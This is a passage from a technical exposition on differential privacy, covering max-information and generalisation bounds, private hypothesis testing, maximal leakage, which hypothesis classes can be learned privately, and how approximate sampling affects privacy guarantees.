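Dwork and colleagues fix a hypothesis y and study g(S) = ln(P(y | S)/P(y)) for a fresh random dataset S. By Jensen's inequality its mean is at most zero, and replacing one record changes it by at most ε. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, then gives

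P[g(S) ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2t²/(nε²)).

The dataset that actually produced y is not a fresh one, since seeing y multiplies the probability of each dataset by e^g. Dwork and colleagues cut the range of g into slices and show that the fast decay outweighs this factor once t is large enough. The result is

I∞^β(S; A(S)) ≤ nε²/2 + ε·√((n/2)·ln(2/β)).

This argument treats the mean of g as if it were zero, although it is usually negative, and the slicing loses a little more. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, follow the log-ratio record by record and obtain

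I∞^β(S; A(S)) ≤ nε²/8 + ε·√((n/2)·ln(1/β)).

For pure differential privacy their proof is short. Because the records are independent, the log-ratio of a dataset is a sum of n terms, one for each record:

Zᵢ = ln[P(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)/P(xᵢ)].

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals P(y | x₁, …, xᵢ)/P(y | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Changing xᵢ changes the numerator by a factor of at most e^ε and doesn't affect the denominator. Therefore, once y and the earlier records are fixed, all possible values of Zᵢ lie in an interval of length ε.

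The average of e^(−Zᵢ) is exactly 1, because weighting P(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ | y, …) by P(xᵢ | y, …) and summing gives the total probability of xᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma, the step behind his inequality, states that a variable Z with values in an interval of length ε satisfies

ln E[e^(t(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ t²ε²/8 for every t.

At t = −1 the left-hand side is E[Zᵢ] + ln 1, so

E[Zᵢ] ≤ ε²/8.

The standard deviation of Zᵢ is at most ε/2, half the length of the interval. The total behaves like a random walk with a small upward drift. After n records, the drift is at most nε²/8 and the random part is of order ε√n/2.

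To turn this into a bound with probability β, take any λ > 0. Hoeffding's lemma at t = λ, together with the bound on the mean, limits the average of e^(λZᵢ) to exp(λ(1 + λ)ε²/8), whatever the earlier records were. Multiplying these limits over all n records and applying Markov's inequality shows that, except with probability β, the total stays below

n(1 + λ)ε²/8 + ln(1/β)/λ.

The best choice is λ = √(8·ln(1/β)/(nε²)), which gives the 2026 bound.

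This step requires the records to be independent. If one record determined another, as with identical twins in the same dataset, changing xᵢ would also change the conditional distribution of later records. The numerator could then change by more than a factor of e^ε.

### Ten thousand records at ε = 0.1

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the choice among the three bounds determines whether there is any guarantee. A one-sided gap of τ = 0.05 means that a hypothesis's accuracy on its sample exceeds its true accuracy by at least five percentage points. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, this has probability at most e^(−50). The table uses β = 0.01 for the two bounds that need it.

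| Bound on max-information | Nats at ε = 0.1 | Limit on the probability of the gap | Largest ε that gives a limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| nε | 1,000 | None | 0.0046 |
| nε²/2 + ε√((n/2)ln(2/β)) | 66 | None | 0.080 |
| nε²/8 + ε√((n/2)ln(1/β)) | 28 | 1.0% | 0.139 |

Multiplying e^(−50) by e^66 gives a number far above 1, so the 2015 bound is useless at this ε. Multiplying it by e^28 instead gives less than one in a billion, and nearly all of the remaining 1% comes from β. Reducing β to 0.000005 raises the 2026 bound to 37 nats but lowers the total probability of the gap to about 8 in a million.

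Randomised response on 10,000 people with evenly split true answers shows how much the general limit could still be improved. At ε = 0.1, each reported answer is true with probability 0.525. The log-ratio for one person is 0.0488 if the reported answer is true and −0.0512 if it is false. Its mean is 0.00125, almost exactly ε²/8, so the ε² term in a bound for all private algorithms could not have a constant below 1/8 at small ε. The total over all 10,000 people has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The 0.01-approximate max-information is about 23 nats, compared with the general limit of 28.

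The bound on E[Zᵢ] also limits the mutual information I between the dataset and the hypothesis to nε²/8. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the absolute value of the expected generalisation gap to √(I/(2n)), which is at most ε/4 here. For small ε, this is half the earlier limit from uniform stability. At ε = 0.1, it is 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.

### Statistical tests

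Max-information applies to any event, so it suits statistical tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers often report a discovery when it falls below 0.05. If they choose the test after looking at the data, false discoveries can occur much more than 5% of the time. The transfer theorem of the previous section does not help here because it is about averages, which change by at most 1/n when one record changes, whereas a p-value can change by more than 0.37/√n.

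Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, solve this by lowering the threshold. If the procedure that selects the test has β-approximate max-information k, then reporting a discovery only when the p-value is at most

(0.05 − β)/e^k

keeps the probability of a false discovery at or below 5%. The proof applies the inequality for bad events to the event "the chosen test has no real effect behind it and a p-value below the threshold".

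For 10,000 independent records and β = 0.01, selection with ε = 0.01 has a max-information of at most 1.6 nats, and the p-value threshold for a test at the 5% level is 0.0077. At ε = 0.1, the max-information bound rises to 28 nats and the threshold falls to about 4 × 10^(−14), which few real effects would reach. A max-information of 28 nats is harmless when the bad event has probability e^(−50), but it makes the bound useless when that probability is 5%, as in a typical significance test.

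### Approximate differential privacy

Under approximate (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the δ terms add up along a chain of single-record replacements, and each replacement multiplies the earlier terms by e^ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−9), an event with probability 0 on one dataset can have probability 1/2 on a dataset that differs in 178 records, and probability 1 on one that differs in 356. In the second case, the output distributions at the two ends of the chain have no outcome in common, so the proof of the linear bound fails. Rogers and colleagues cite a construction which implies that, for some distributions of datasets, the max-information is much larger than it can be for independent records.

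For independent records they prove that the approximate max-information is of order

nε² + n·√(δ/ε), with β of order e^(−nε²) + n·√(δ/ε).

The result holds for ε up to 1/2 and δ below ε, but its constants are unspecified. Even if they were all 1, reaching β = 0.01 with 10,000 records and ε = 0.1 would require a δ of about 10^(−13).

The restriction to independent records also affects composition. Rogers and colleagues construct two algorithms that together reveal the entire dataset, even though the first has a short output and the second satisfies approximate differential privacy. Given the first output, the records are no longer independent, so the second algorithm's max-information bound no longer applies. If the approximately private algorithm runs first, on independent records, the max-information bounds add up. With pure differential privacy, the order makes no difference because the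 linear bound holds for every distribution.

Lampert and colleagues give explicit constants. For β > nδ, let β₀ = β − nδ. The approximate max-information is then at most

nε²/8 + ε·√((n/2)·ln(1/β₀)) + (nδ/β₀)·c,

where c depends on ε, β₀ and n and is about 1.45 for the values used here. With 10,000 records, ε = 0.1, β = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−8), the bound is 27.71 nats, compared with 27.67 for pure differential privacy. A δ this small costs almost nothing.

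They also prove that no finite bound is possible when β is below nδ. Their counterexample is the earlier algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record with its position, except that it does so only with probability nδ and otherwise publishes nothing. This lowers its δ from 1/n to the required value, still with ε = 0. Suppose each record is equally likely to take any of M values. The event that the published record matches the dataset has probability nδ, but for an independent dataset it has probability only nδ/M. Hence

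I∞^β ≥ ln M + ln(1 − β/(nδ)),

which grows without limit as M increases. A small δ protects each person separately, but the probability that somebody's record leaks can be n times as large, and β has to cover it.

Lampert and colleagues also prove a finite bound for every positive β when the limit is on the Rényi divergence of a single finite order α > 1. As α goes to infinity, this bound becomes the one for pure differential privacy, with ln(2/β) in place of ln(1/β).

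### Maximal leakage

Maximal leakage avoids β altogether. For an algorithm with finitely many possible outputs, it is

L(S → Y) = ln Σ_y max_s P(y | s),

where the maximum runs over all datasets that can occur. It equals the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can improve somebody's chance of guessing any fact about S, whichever fact they care about.

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, prove that

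P[(S, Y) is bad] ≤ e^L · q,

with q as before. To see why, let m(y) be the largest value of P(y | s). The pair (s, y) has probability P(s)·P(y | s), which is at most P(s)·m(y). Summing over the datasets that are bad for y gives at most q·m(y), and summing over y gives q·e^L.

Under ε-differential privacy, m(y) is at most e^(nε) times the probability of y on any fixed dataset, so the leakage is at most nε. In general, leakage lies between the mutual information and the max-information. So when the only available bound is the one linear in n, leakage gives a guarantee at least as good as max-information does.

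The leakage bound's advantage is clearest for short outputs. An algorithm that chooses among 100 hypotheses has a leakage of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and its probability of overfitting by 0.05 on 10,000 records is at most 100·e^(−50). The approximate max-information bound for short outputs is never lower than about 20·e^(−25), because lowering β raises the factor 100/β.

Approximate max-information can also be large for a trivial reason. Suppose the data consist of one bit that equals 1 with probability 2β, and the algorithm publishes it. The leakage is ln 2. But the event that both the bit and the output are 1 has probability 2β, compared with 4β² under independence, so the approximate max-information is at least ln(1/(4β)), which is 3.2 nats at β = 0.01. (Esposito and colleagues give ln(1/β), because they use β² for the probability under independence.)

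For large samples at moderate ε, approximate max-information is usually far better than leakage. Leakage depends on which datasets are possible but not on how likely they are, so the cancellation of independent log-ratios does not reduce it. In the survey of 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, each person contributes ln(2e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≈ 0.0488 nats, for a total leakage of 488 nats. The survey's 0.01-approximate max-information was about 23.

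### Counting the possible datasets

The bounds so far hold whatever values a record can take. If each record takes one of only v values and the algorithm ignores the order of the records, the output depends only on how often each value occurs. There are at most (n + 1)^(v−1) possible lists of counts, so the leakage and the mutual information are both at most (v − 1)·ln(n + 1), whether or not the algorithm is private.

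Privacy can reduce this further, because datasets with similar counts produce similar output distributions. In *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026) divide the possible counts into a grid and pick one representative dataset from each cell. They average the representatives' output distributions to obtain a reference distribution Q. For any Q, the mutual information is at most the average KL divergence from A(S) to Q.

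Earlier work by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues counted only the contribution to Q from the representative closest to S. Liu and colleagues observe that the other representatives contribute too. If Qᵢ is the closest representative's output distribution and Q_b is another representative's, then the probability of any event under Q_b is at least e^(−D∞(Qᵢ‖Q_b)) times its probability under Qᵢ. Group privacy limits this max-divergence to ε times the number of records in which the two representatives differ. Including all of these contributions makes Q larger wherever Qᵢ is large, which lowers the KL divergence.

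The sharpest version for small v considers only typical datasets, whose counts are close to their expected values. For 10,000 yes/no records at ε = 0.1, including the contribution of the other representatives lowers its bound on the mutual information from 5.8 to 5.5 nats. But an algorithm that ignores the order of the records can reveal at most the entropy of the number of "yes" records, which is no more than 5.33 nats, so privacy isn't the limiting factor at this ε. At ε = 0.01, the improved bound is about 3.2 nats, while the record-by-record argument gives nε²/8 = 0.125. For yes/no records and this sample size, nε²/8 is the smaller bound up to an ε of about 0.06, above which counting gives a smaller one.

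The next table compares the measures at ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, again for a one-sided gap of 0.05. For approximate max-information, β takes the value that gives the best guarantee.

| Measure | Any private algorithm, nats | Limit on the gap's probability | Yes/no records, order ignored, nats | Limit on the gap's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate max-information | 37 | 8 × 10^(−6) | 30 | 3 × 10^(−9) |
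| Maximal leakage | 1,000 | None | 9.2 | 2 × 10^(−18) |
| Mutual information | 12.5 | 0.26 | 5.3 | 0.12 |

Mutual information has the smallest values in nats in both cases, but among the limits that say anything at all it is much the weakest. It is better suited to the expected gap. (Liu and colleagues write that inequality for the expected absolute gap, which cannot be right. A hypothesis fixed in advance has zero mutual information with the sample, but its training and population errors still differ by chance.)

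Yes/no records also leave little room for overfitting, because every hypothesis has a gap no larger than the error in a single proportion. A gap of 0.05 in either direction therefore has probability at most 2e^(−50) for any algorithm. Overfitting becomes a serious problem when records can take many values, but the counting bounds then quickly become too large to help. Liu and colleagues consider ten million records with a million possible values, as in logs of search queries, and find that their improvement over earlier counting bounds is substantial only for small ε. At ε = 0.1, their grid bound for this case is about 2.4 million nats, compared with one million for the linear bound and 12,500 for nε²/8.

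## Which classes of hypotheses can be learned under a bounded max-divergence?

A class of hypotheses has an accurate learner with pure differential privacy exactly when there is a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses fixed before seeing any data, that meets one condition. For every sample of n records that some hypothesis in the class fits, the prior must give the hypotheses that fit the sample a total probability of at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n. Every finite class meets this condition, and so do some infinite ones, but the class of threshold rules on the real line does not. More classes can be learned with approximate differential privacy, but threshold rules on the real line still cannot.

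### Learning with a privacy requirement

The standard model of learning from examples is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Each record consists of a point x, such as a patient's marker levels, and a label that is 0 or 1. A class H is a set of hypotheses. The n records are independent draws from an unknown population whose labels all agree with some hypothesis in H. For every such population, the learner must return a hypothesis with population error at most τ, except with probability β. A proper learner returns only members of H, while an improper one may return any hypothesis.

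Without privacy, the necessary sample size is proportional to the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way.

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) defined private PAC learning by adding differential privacy to the requirements of PAC learning. The learner must be private on every dataset, including those that no hypothesis in the class H fits, but it has to be accurate only on typical samples from populations that some hypothesis in H fits.

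### Finite classes

The exponential mechanism, which gives each hypothesis the weight exp(−ε·errors/2), learns any finite class. The true hypothesis makes no errors, so its weight is 1 and the weights sum to at least 1. The mechanism therefore picks each hypothesis with probability at most its weight.

Consider a hypothesis with population error above τ. Each record multiplies its weight by e^(−ε/2) if the hypothesis gets the record wrong, which happens with probability above τ. Averaged over samples, the weight is therefore at most

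(1 − τ(1 − e^(−ε/2)))^n ≤ exp(−nτ(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the learner fails with probability at most β if

n ≥ ln(|H|/β)/(τ(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

For a million hypotheses, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 430 records at ε = 1 and 3,450 at ε = 0.1. As ε goes to infinity, it falls to about 170 records, the usual bound without privacy.

*What Can We Learn Privately?* also covers populations that no hypothesis fits perfectly, where the learner has to come within τ of the best error in the class. The sample size is then of order

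(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max(1/(ετ), 1/τ²).

When ε is at least τ, the second term in the maximum is the larger one, and it is the same as without privacy.

### Representation dimension

The bound ln|H| can far exceed the sample size a learner needs. Suppose each hypothesis labels exactly one of N points 1 and all the others 0. This class has VC dimension 1, but every proper learner with pure privacy, including the exponential mechanism, needs a sample that grows as ln N. *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) shows that an improper learner needs only a constant number of records, however large N is.

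Their learner first draws a small random collection of hypotheses without looking at the data, then runs the exponential mechanism on that collection. For the single-point class, the collection can contain the rule "always 0" and some random rules that label each point 1 with probability τ/4. If the true point makes up at most τ of the population, "always 0" has error at most τ. Otherwise, a random rule labels the true point correctly with probability τ/4. When it does, it mislabels at most τ/4 of the population on average, so its error exceeds τ with probability at most 1/4. Each random rule therefore has error at most τ with probability at least 3τ/16. At τ = 0.1, a collection of 160 random rules contains such a rule with probability at least 95%.

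A random collection of hypotheses represents H if, for every population that H can explain, it has probability at least 3/4 of containing a hypothesis with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of H is the logarithm of the smallest size such a collection can have.

No private learner can do much better, because the max-divergence between its output distributions on any two datasets of n records is at most nε. Suppose a learner given n records from a population returns a hypothesis with error at most 1/4 with probability at least 3/4, and let S₀ be a fixed dataset of n records chosen independently of the population. On S₀, the learner must return such a hypothesis with probability at least (3/4)·e^(−nε). About 1.85·e^(nε) independent runs on S₀ therefore form a random collection of the required kind, so the representation dimension is at most about nε + 0.6. For fixed ε, τ and β,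 the sample size that pure privacy requires is thus proportional to the representation dimension.

### One prior for every sample

A single distribution over hypotheses can replace the random collections. A sample is consistent if some hypothesis in H fits all its labels. For each n, let ωₙ be the smallest number such that some prior assigns, for every consistent sample of size n, a total probability of at least 1/ωₙ to the hypotheses that fit it. If the prior labels each point by a fair coin flip, this probability is at least 2^(−n), so ωₙ is at most 2^n.

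In *A Unified Characterization of Private Learnability via Graph Theory*, Alon, Moran and colleagues (2023) prove that either ωₙ = 2^n for every n, so that no prior ever beats coin flipping, or ωₙ is at most a polynomial in n. The class has a pure private learner exactly when the polynomial bound holds. They call ωₙ the fractional clique number, after a graph in which an edge joins two consistent samples if they label some point differently. The fractional clique dimension is the largest n for which ωₙ = 2^n, so it is finite exactly when a pure private learner exists.

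The proof turns a small advantage over coin flipping into a large one. If a prior beats coin flipping at a single sample size, then for any population that H can explain, a hypothesis drawn from the prior has error somewhat below 1/2 with probability at least some fixed c. Given a consistent sample of size n, the proof draws a number of hypotheses proportional to ln n and takes their majority vote. The vote fits the whole sample if each hypothesis does slightly better than chance on a version of the sample reweighted to emphasise the records that earlier hypotheses got wrong. The probability that they all do so is at least c raised to a multiple of ln n, which is 1 divided by a polynomial in n. The degree of the polynomial depends on the size of the initial advantage, and Alon and colleagues leave open whether the fractional clique dimension alone can bound the degree.

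The single-point class shows how large the advantage can be. Let the prior return "always 0" with probability 1/2, and otherwise a random rule that labels each point 1 with probability 1/n. A sample with only zeros gets at least 1/2. Any other consistent sample has one point labelled 1 and at most n − 1 points labelled 0, so it gets at least

(1/2)·(1/n)·(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ 1/(2en).

For n = 100 this is 1/544, whereas coin flipping gives 2^(−100). The argument does not depend on the number of points, so it also works if there are infinitely many. Mixing the priors for all n, with weights proportional to 1/n², gives a single prior that works for every sample size, but the guaranteed probability is smaller by a factor of about 1.65n².

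### Stability relative to a prior

Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, call a learner stable at order α if there is a prior P such that, for every population, the Rényi divergence Dα(A(S)‖P) grows more slowly than n, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The prior may depend on the class and the learner but not on the population. They prove that, for every α from 1 to infinity, a class has a pure private learner exactly when it has a PAC learner that is stable at order α.

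Privacy alone doesn't make a learner stable in this sense. If P is the learner's output distribution on a fixed dataset S₀, privacy guarantees only that the divergence is at most nε, a bound that grows linearly with n for fixed ε. The proof therefore constructs a different learner for the same class.

Let P be a prior under which the hypotheses that fit any consistent sample of size n have total probability at least 1/q(n), for some polynomial q. The new learner draws hypotheses from P until one fits every record, and returns that one. Its output distribution is P conditioned on fitting the sample. As in the earlier conditioning example, the divergence is the same at every order:

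Dα(A(S)‖P) = −ln P(h fits S) ≤ ln q(n).

The right-hand side grows only as ln n.

The bound on the max-divergence also shows that this redrawing learner is accurate. A hypothesis drawn from P without looking at the data has a population error above τ and fits all n records with probability at most (1 − τ)^n. Conditioning on a good fit multiplies this probability by at most q(n), so the learner returns a hypothesis with error above τ with probability at most q(n)·(1 − τ)^n. For the single-point class with 10,000 records, its error is at most 0.14% with 95% confidence. Moran and colleagues obtain an expected error of order √(ln(n)/n) from a standard theorem that requires only the KL divergence.

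### From stability back to privacy

To prove the converse, it is enough to bound the KL divergence, the weakest order. Suppose a learner beats random guessing on samples of some fixed size, and its output has a bounded expected KL divergence from a prior. Moran and colleagues first run it on small subsamples, again chosen to emphasise records that earlier hypotheses got wrong. The number of subsamples is proportional to ln n, and a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses fits the whole sample. The divergences of the separate runs add up, so the vote has a KL divergence of at most C·ln n from a new prior P*, for some constant C. P* is the distribution of the majority vote of independent draws from the old prior.

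Now take any consistent sample S of size n. Draw n·ln(4n) records from it with replacement and give them to the improved learner. With probability at least 3/4 every record of S appears at least once, and the output then fits S. Let Q be the distribution of this output. Its KL divergence from P* is at most C·ln n, up to a slightly larger constant. Because KL is an average log-ratio, the log-ratio ln(Q/P*) exceeds twice that bound with probability at most about 1/2. With probability of about 1/4 or more, then, the output both fits S and has a log-ratio of at most 2C·ln n. Under P*, the hypotheses that fit S therefore have a total probability of roughly at least

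(1/4)·n^(−2C).

This is the condition on the prior, so the class has a pure private learner.

### Thresholds, and why the redrawing learner isn't private

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease when a marker reaches some threshold t, and the marker has N possible levels. There are N + 1 thresholds, including one above all the levels. For any consistent sample, at least one threshold fits, and a uniform prior gives that threshold probability 1/(N + 1). The redrawing learner therefore has a max-divergence of at most ln(N + 1) from the prior, or about 6.9 for N = 1,000.

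Let S be a sample in which the highest healthy patient has level 300 and the lowest sick patient has level 340. The 40 thresholds from 301 to 340 fit S, and the divergence of A(S) from the prior is ln(1001/40) ≈ 3.2 at every order. Replacing the healthy patient at level 300 with one at level 320 gives a neighbouring sample S', which only the 20 thresholds from 321 to 340 fit. The other 20 have a total probability of 1/2 under A(S) and zero under A(S'), so D∞(A(S)‖A(S')) is infinite, although both output distributions are close to the prior.

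The theorem of Moran and colleagues guarantees that a class with a stable learner also has a private one, but the two learners can be different algorithms.

In this case, a small change makes the redrawing learner private. Instead of rejecting every hypothesis that makes an error, give h the weight P(h)·exp(−ε·errors/2). This is the exponential mechanism with a prior, and it is ε-differentially private for the same reason as before. On a consistent sample, the weights sum to at least 1/q(n), so the output has a max-divergence of at most ln q(n) from the prior. The earlier calculation for finite classes then shows that the error exceeds τ with probability at most

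q(n)·exp(−nτ(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

The exponential eventually exceeds any polynomial, so every class with a suitable prior has a pure private learner. For the single-point class at ε = 1, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, 261 records are enough regardless of the number of points.

For thresholds at the same settings, q is N + 1. The learner needs about 250 records for a thousand levels, 430 for a million and 1,200 for 2^64. Without privacy, 29 records are enough for any N, because the learner can return the lowest level among the sick patients. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014) cites a proof by Feldman and Xiao that every pure private learner for thresholds, proper or improper, needs a sample that grows at least in proportion to ln N.

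### The real line

If the marker can take any real value, no sample size is enough. We can show this by building samples through repeated bisection of the interval from 0 to 1. The first record is at 1/2. If its label is 1, the threshold is at or below 1/2 and the next record is at 1/4. If its label is 0, the next record is at 3/4. Continuing for n steps produces 2^n different samples, each of which fits some threshold. Any two of them give different labels to some point they share, so no hypothesis fits both.

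Under any prior, the probabilities of fitting these 2^n samples add up to at most 1, so at least one sample has probability no more than 2^(−n), the chance of guessing all n labels by coin flips. This holds for every n, so pure private learning is impossible. By the theorem of Moran and colleagues, even the KL divergence of a PAC learner for these thresholds from a fixed prior cannot grow more slowly than n.

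With 1,023 levels, the bisection stops after 10 records and produces 1,024 samples. The uniform prior gives each of them 1/1,024, and no prior can give more than that to every one.

### Approximate privacy and the Littlestone dimension

Bisection is a special case of a mistake tree. Each node of the tree is a point, and its two branches correspond to the labels 0 and 1. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some hypothesis in H. This dimension is 10 for thresholds on 1,023 levels and infinite for thresholds on the real line. It also equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when an adversary chooses the points one at a time and reveals each label after the learner's prediction.

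If δ must shrink faster than any power of 1/n, a class has a PAC learner with approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they still can't be learned privately. Alon and colleagues restate the condition using sets of pairwise contradictory samples, like those from the bisection. If H has such sets of 2^n samples for every n, it can't be learned with approximate privacy; otherwise the size of these sets is at most polynomial in n. Pure privacy can fail even in the polynomial case, because ωₙ can be much larger than the largest such set.

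In the class of lines on a p × p grid, where p is prime and arithmetic is modulo p, each hypothesis labels the points of one line 1. Two points labelled 1 determine the line, so the Littlestone dimension is 2. According to *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026), the representation dimension is nevertheless proportional to ln p, while an approximately private learner needs a sample whose size doesn't depend on p. A class containing the lines of infinitely many such grids, one for each prime, has an approximately private learner but no purely private one.

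The allowance δ can cover hypotheses that are possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which is where the redrawing learner fails. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, use this to learn linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin. Their candidates are the subspaces spanned by training points labelled 1, so deleting a record can remove a candidate. But each candidate that depends on that record contains a smaller one that survives the deletion, spanned by the remaining training points inside it. The algorithm is an exponential mechanism in which each reduction of one dimension multiplies a candidate's weight by more than 8/δ. The surviving candidates therefore outweigh the vanishing ones, whose total probability is below δ. For general classes, Moran and Yan replace dimension with a more abstract rank.

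### Sample sizes compared

The next table shows how the sample size grows for fixed accuracy and privacy parameters. Here v is the VC dimension, d is the Littlestone dimension, and log* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of N to reach 1 or less. log* N grows very slowly, and is 5 for N = 2^65536.

| Class | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Single points among N | Constant | Constant |
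| Thresholds on N levels | ln N | About log* N |
| Lines on a p × p grid | ln p | Independent of p |
| Thresholds on the real line | Impossible | Impossible |
| Any class | Representation dimension | At least v + log* d, at most d·ln d |

The upper bound in the last row has improved quickly. The first general bound, from 2020, was doubly exponential in d. Later work reduced it to about d⁶ and then d⁵, and Moran and Yan reached d·ln d in October 2026. Thresholds need far fewer records than this bound, and several researchers had conjectured that a polynomial in v and log* d might be enough for every class, or had asked whether it is.

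*Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, November 2026) disproves the conjecture by constructing classes with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension d that need at least on the order of d·ln d records at ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1). Moran and Yan's bound therefore has the best possible dependence on d, up to a constant factor.

Each of these classes hides a chain of about d nested sets, and every training record identifies one set in the chain. Stemmer and Tsfadia show how to use an accurate classifier to find an element of the largest set. This is easy without privacy, because the largest set contains every other set in the chain, but it is harder for a private algorithm. Each element first enters the chain at some level. Without the records from that level, about d⁴ equally likely sets could fill the gap, each adding different new elements, so the algorithm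 would output an element that is new at that level with probability at most about 1/d⁴. Roughly n/d records come from each level, and by the bound for groups, restoring them multiplies this probability by a factor at most exponential in n/d (apart from a small contribution from δ). For the probabilities at all d levels to add up to a likely success, this factor must be at least of order d³, so n must be at least of order d·ln d.

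Even the VC dimension v and the Littlestone dimension d together do not determine the sample size under approximate privacy, because Dharangutte and Sanyal construct pairs of classes that share both dimensions but need different sample sizes. The difference arises because independent learning problems each add to the number of records needed. For example, learning a box in k dimensions, with N levels in each, takes about k·log* N records, whereas the earlier lower bound was k + log* N. No known quantity gives the sample size of every class up to a constant factor under approximate privacy, as the representation dimension does under pure privacy.

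### Replicability

Approximate privacy is also closely related to replicability. An algorithm is replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same population, with the same random coin flips, return exactly the same hypothesis with high probability. For the lines on a grid, two samples that each contain at least two points labelled 1 lead to the same line. For thresholds on the real line, the lowest level among sick patients differs between samples, and by the results above no learner can be replicable for every population.

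A replicable algorithm can be made private by running it on separate parts of the data with the same coin flips. Most runs return the same hypothesis, and one record affects only one run, so that hypothesis can be selected privately by a noisy vote. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) also gives a conversion in the other direction. It turns a private algorithm that has finitely many possible outputs and needs n records into a replicable one whose required number of records grows slightly faster than n². Similar conversions connect both properties to bounded max-information on independent records.

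Moran and colleagues use priors to compare pure and approximate privacy. Pure privacy corresponds to a small KL divergence from a single prior that serves all populations. For approximate privacy, the prior may depend on the population, so it can favour hypotheses that are accurate on that population even though the learner doesn't know what the population is.

These equivalences ignore computing time. Bun and colleagues construct a problem that a differentially private algorithm can solve efficiently, but an efficient replicable algorithm for it would break public-key cryptography.

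## Can a real computation keep the divergence bounded?

A program can keep the max-divergence at or below a chosen ε, and for convex training losses it can do so in polynomial time. But a program that follows a private algorithm very closely can still have an infinite max-divergence because it samples only approximately from the intended distribution or because the computer rounds numbers.

### Drawing from the exponential mechanism

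Suppose each hypothesis is a list of d real parameters θ, such as the coefficients of a diagnostic rule. The exponential mechanism draws θ from a density proportional to exp(−f(θ)), where f is the training loss multiplied by a constant that depends on ε. A program can easily compute exp(−f(θ)) at any single point, but to turn these weights into probabilities it must integrate them over all d dimensions. With d = 10, even a coarse grid for approximating the integral, with 100 values per parameter, has 10^20 points.

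A one-dimensional density whose logarithm is concave is easy to sample exactly, because adaptive rejection sampling doesn't require knowing its integral. *Asymptotically Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed-Budget under Differential Privacy* (2026) can use this method to find the best of several options privately because its multidimensional density is a product of one-dimensional ones.

In most other cases, programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A typical example, the Metropolis chain, starts at some θ and repeatedly proposes a random move. It accepts or rejects each move by comparing f at the two points, without computing the integral. The distribution of its position approaches the target density but usually doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps. Ganesh and Talwar (2020) point out in *Faster Differentially Private Samplers via Rényi Divergence Analysis of Discretized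 Langevin MCMC* that for some simple functions on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, the chain is not private after any polynomial number of steps. Most of the guarantees below therefore assume that f is convex.

### Why a small total variation distance is not enough

Let P and Q be the intended output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and let P̃ and Q̃ be the distributions that the program actually produces. If each is within total variation distance ξ of the intended one, then for every event E

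P̃(E) ≤ P(E) + ξ ≤ e^ε·Q(E) + ξ ≤ e^ε·Q̃(E) + (1 + e^ε)·ξ.

The program therefore satisfies approximate differential privacy with δ = (1 + e^ε)ξ, but it may fail pure differential privacy for every finite ε.

For example, suppose the chain starts at the parameters that fit the training data best, and rejects half the moves it proposes from there. After 100 steps it is still at its starting point with probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). This probability adds almost nothing to the total variation distance. But on a neighbouring dataset the chain starts elsewhere and lands on exactly that point with probability zero, so the max-divergence is infinite.

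Starting both chains at the same point makes the ratio finite, but the ratio then grows as the chains run longer. If the two rejection rates at the starting point are 0.51 and 0.50, the probabilities of never having moved differ by a factor of 1.02^100 ≈ 7.2 after 100 steps and about 52 after 200.

A small total variation distance doesn't even guarantee a small KL divergence. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2022) compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one that moves probability ξ into a subinterval of length ξe^(−1/ξ). The total variation distance is about ξ, but the KL divergence from the second distribution to the first is close to 1, and the max-divergence is 1/ξ, which is 100 when ξ = 0.01.

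An approximation error measured by the max-divergence itself would be harmless. If the program's output distribution has a max-divergence of at most ρ from the intended one, in both directions and for every dataset, the triangle inequality gives

D∞(P̃‖Q̃) ≤ ρ + ε + ρ = ε + 2ρ.

### Smoothing the samples

One way to control the ratio is to divide the parameter space into a grid. If a cell has probability c, a total variation error of ρc multiplies that probability by a factor between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. Earlier algorithms ran a random walk on such a grid, but a smaller ρ requires a finer grid, and the number of steps grows as 1/ρ².

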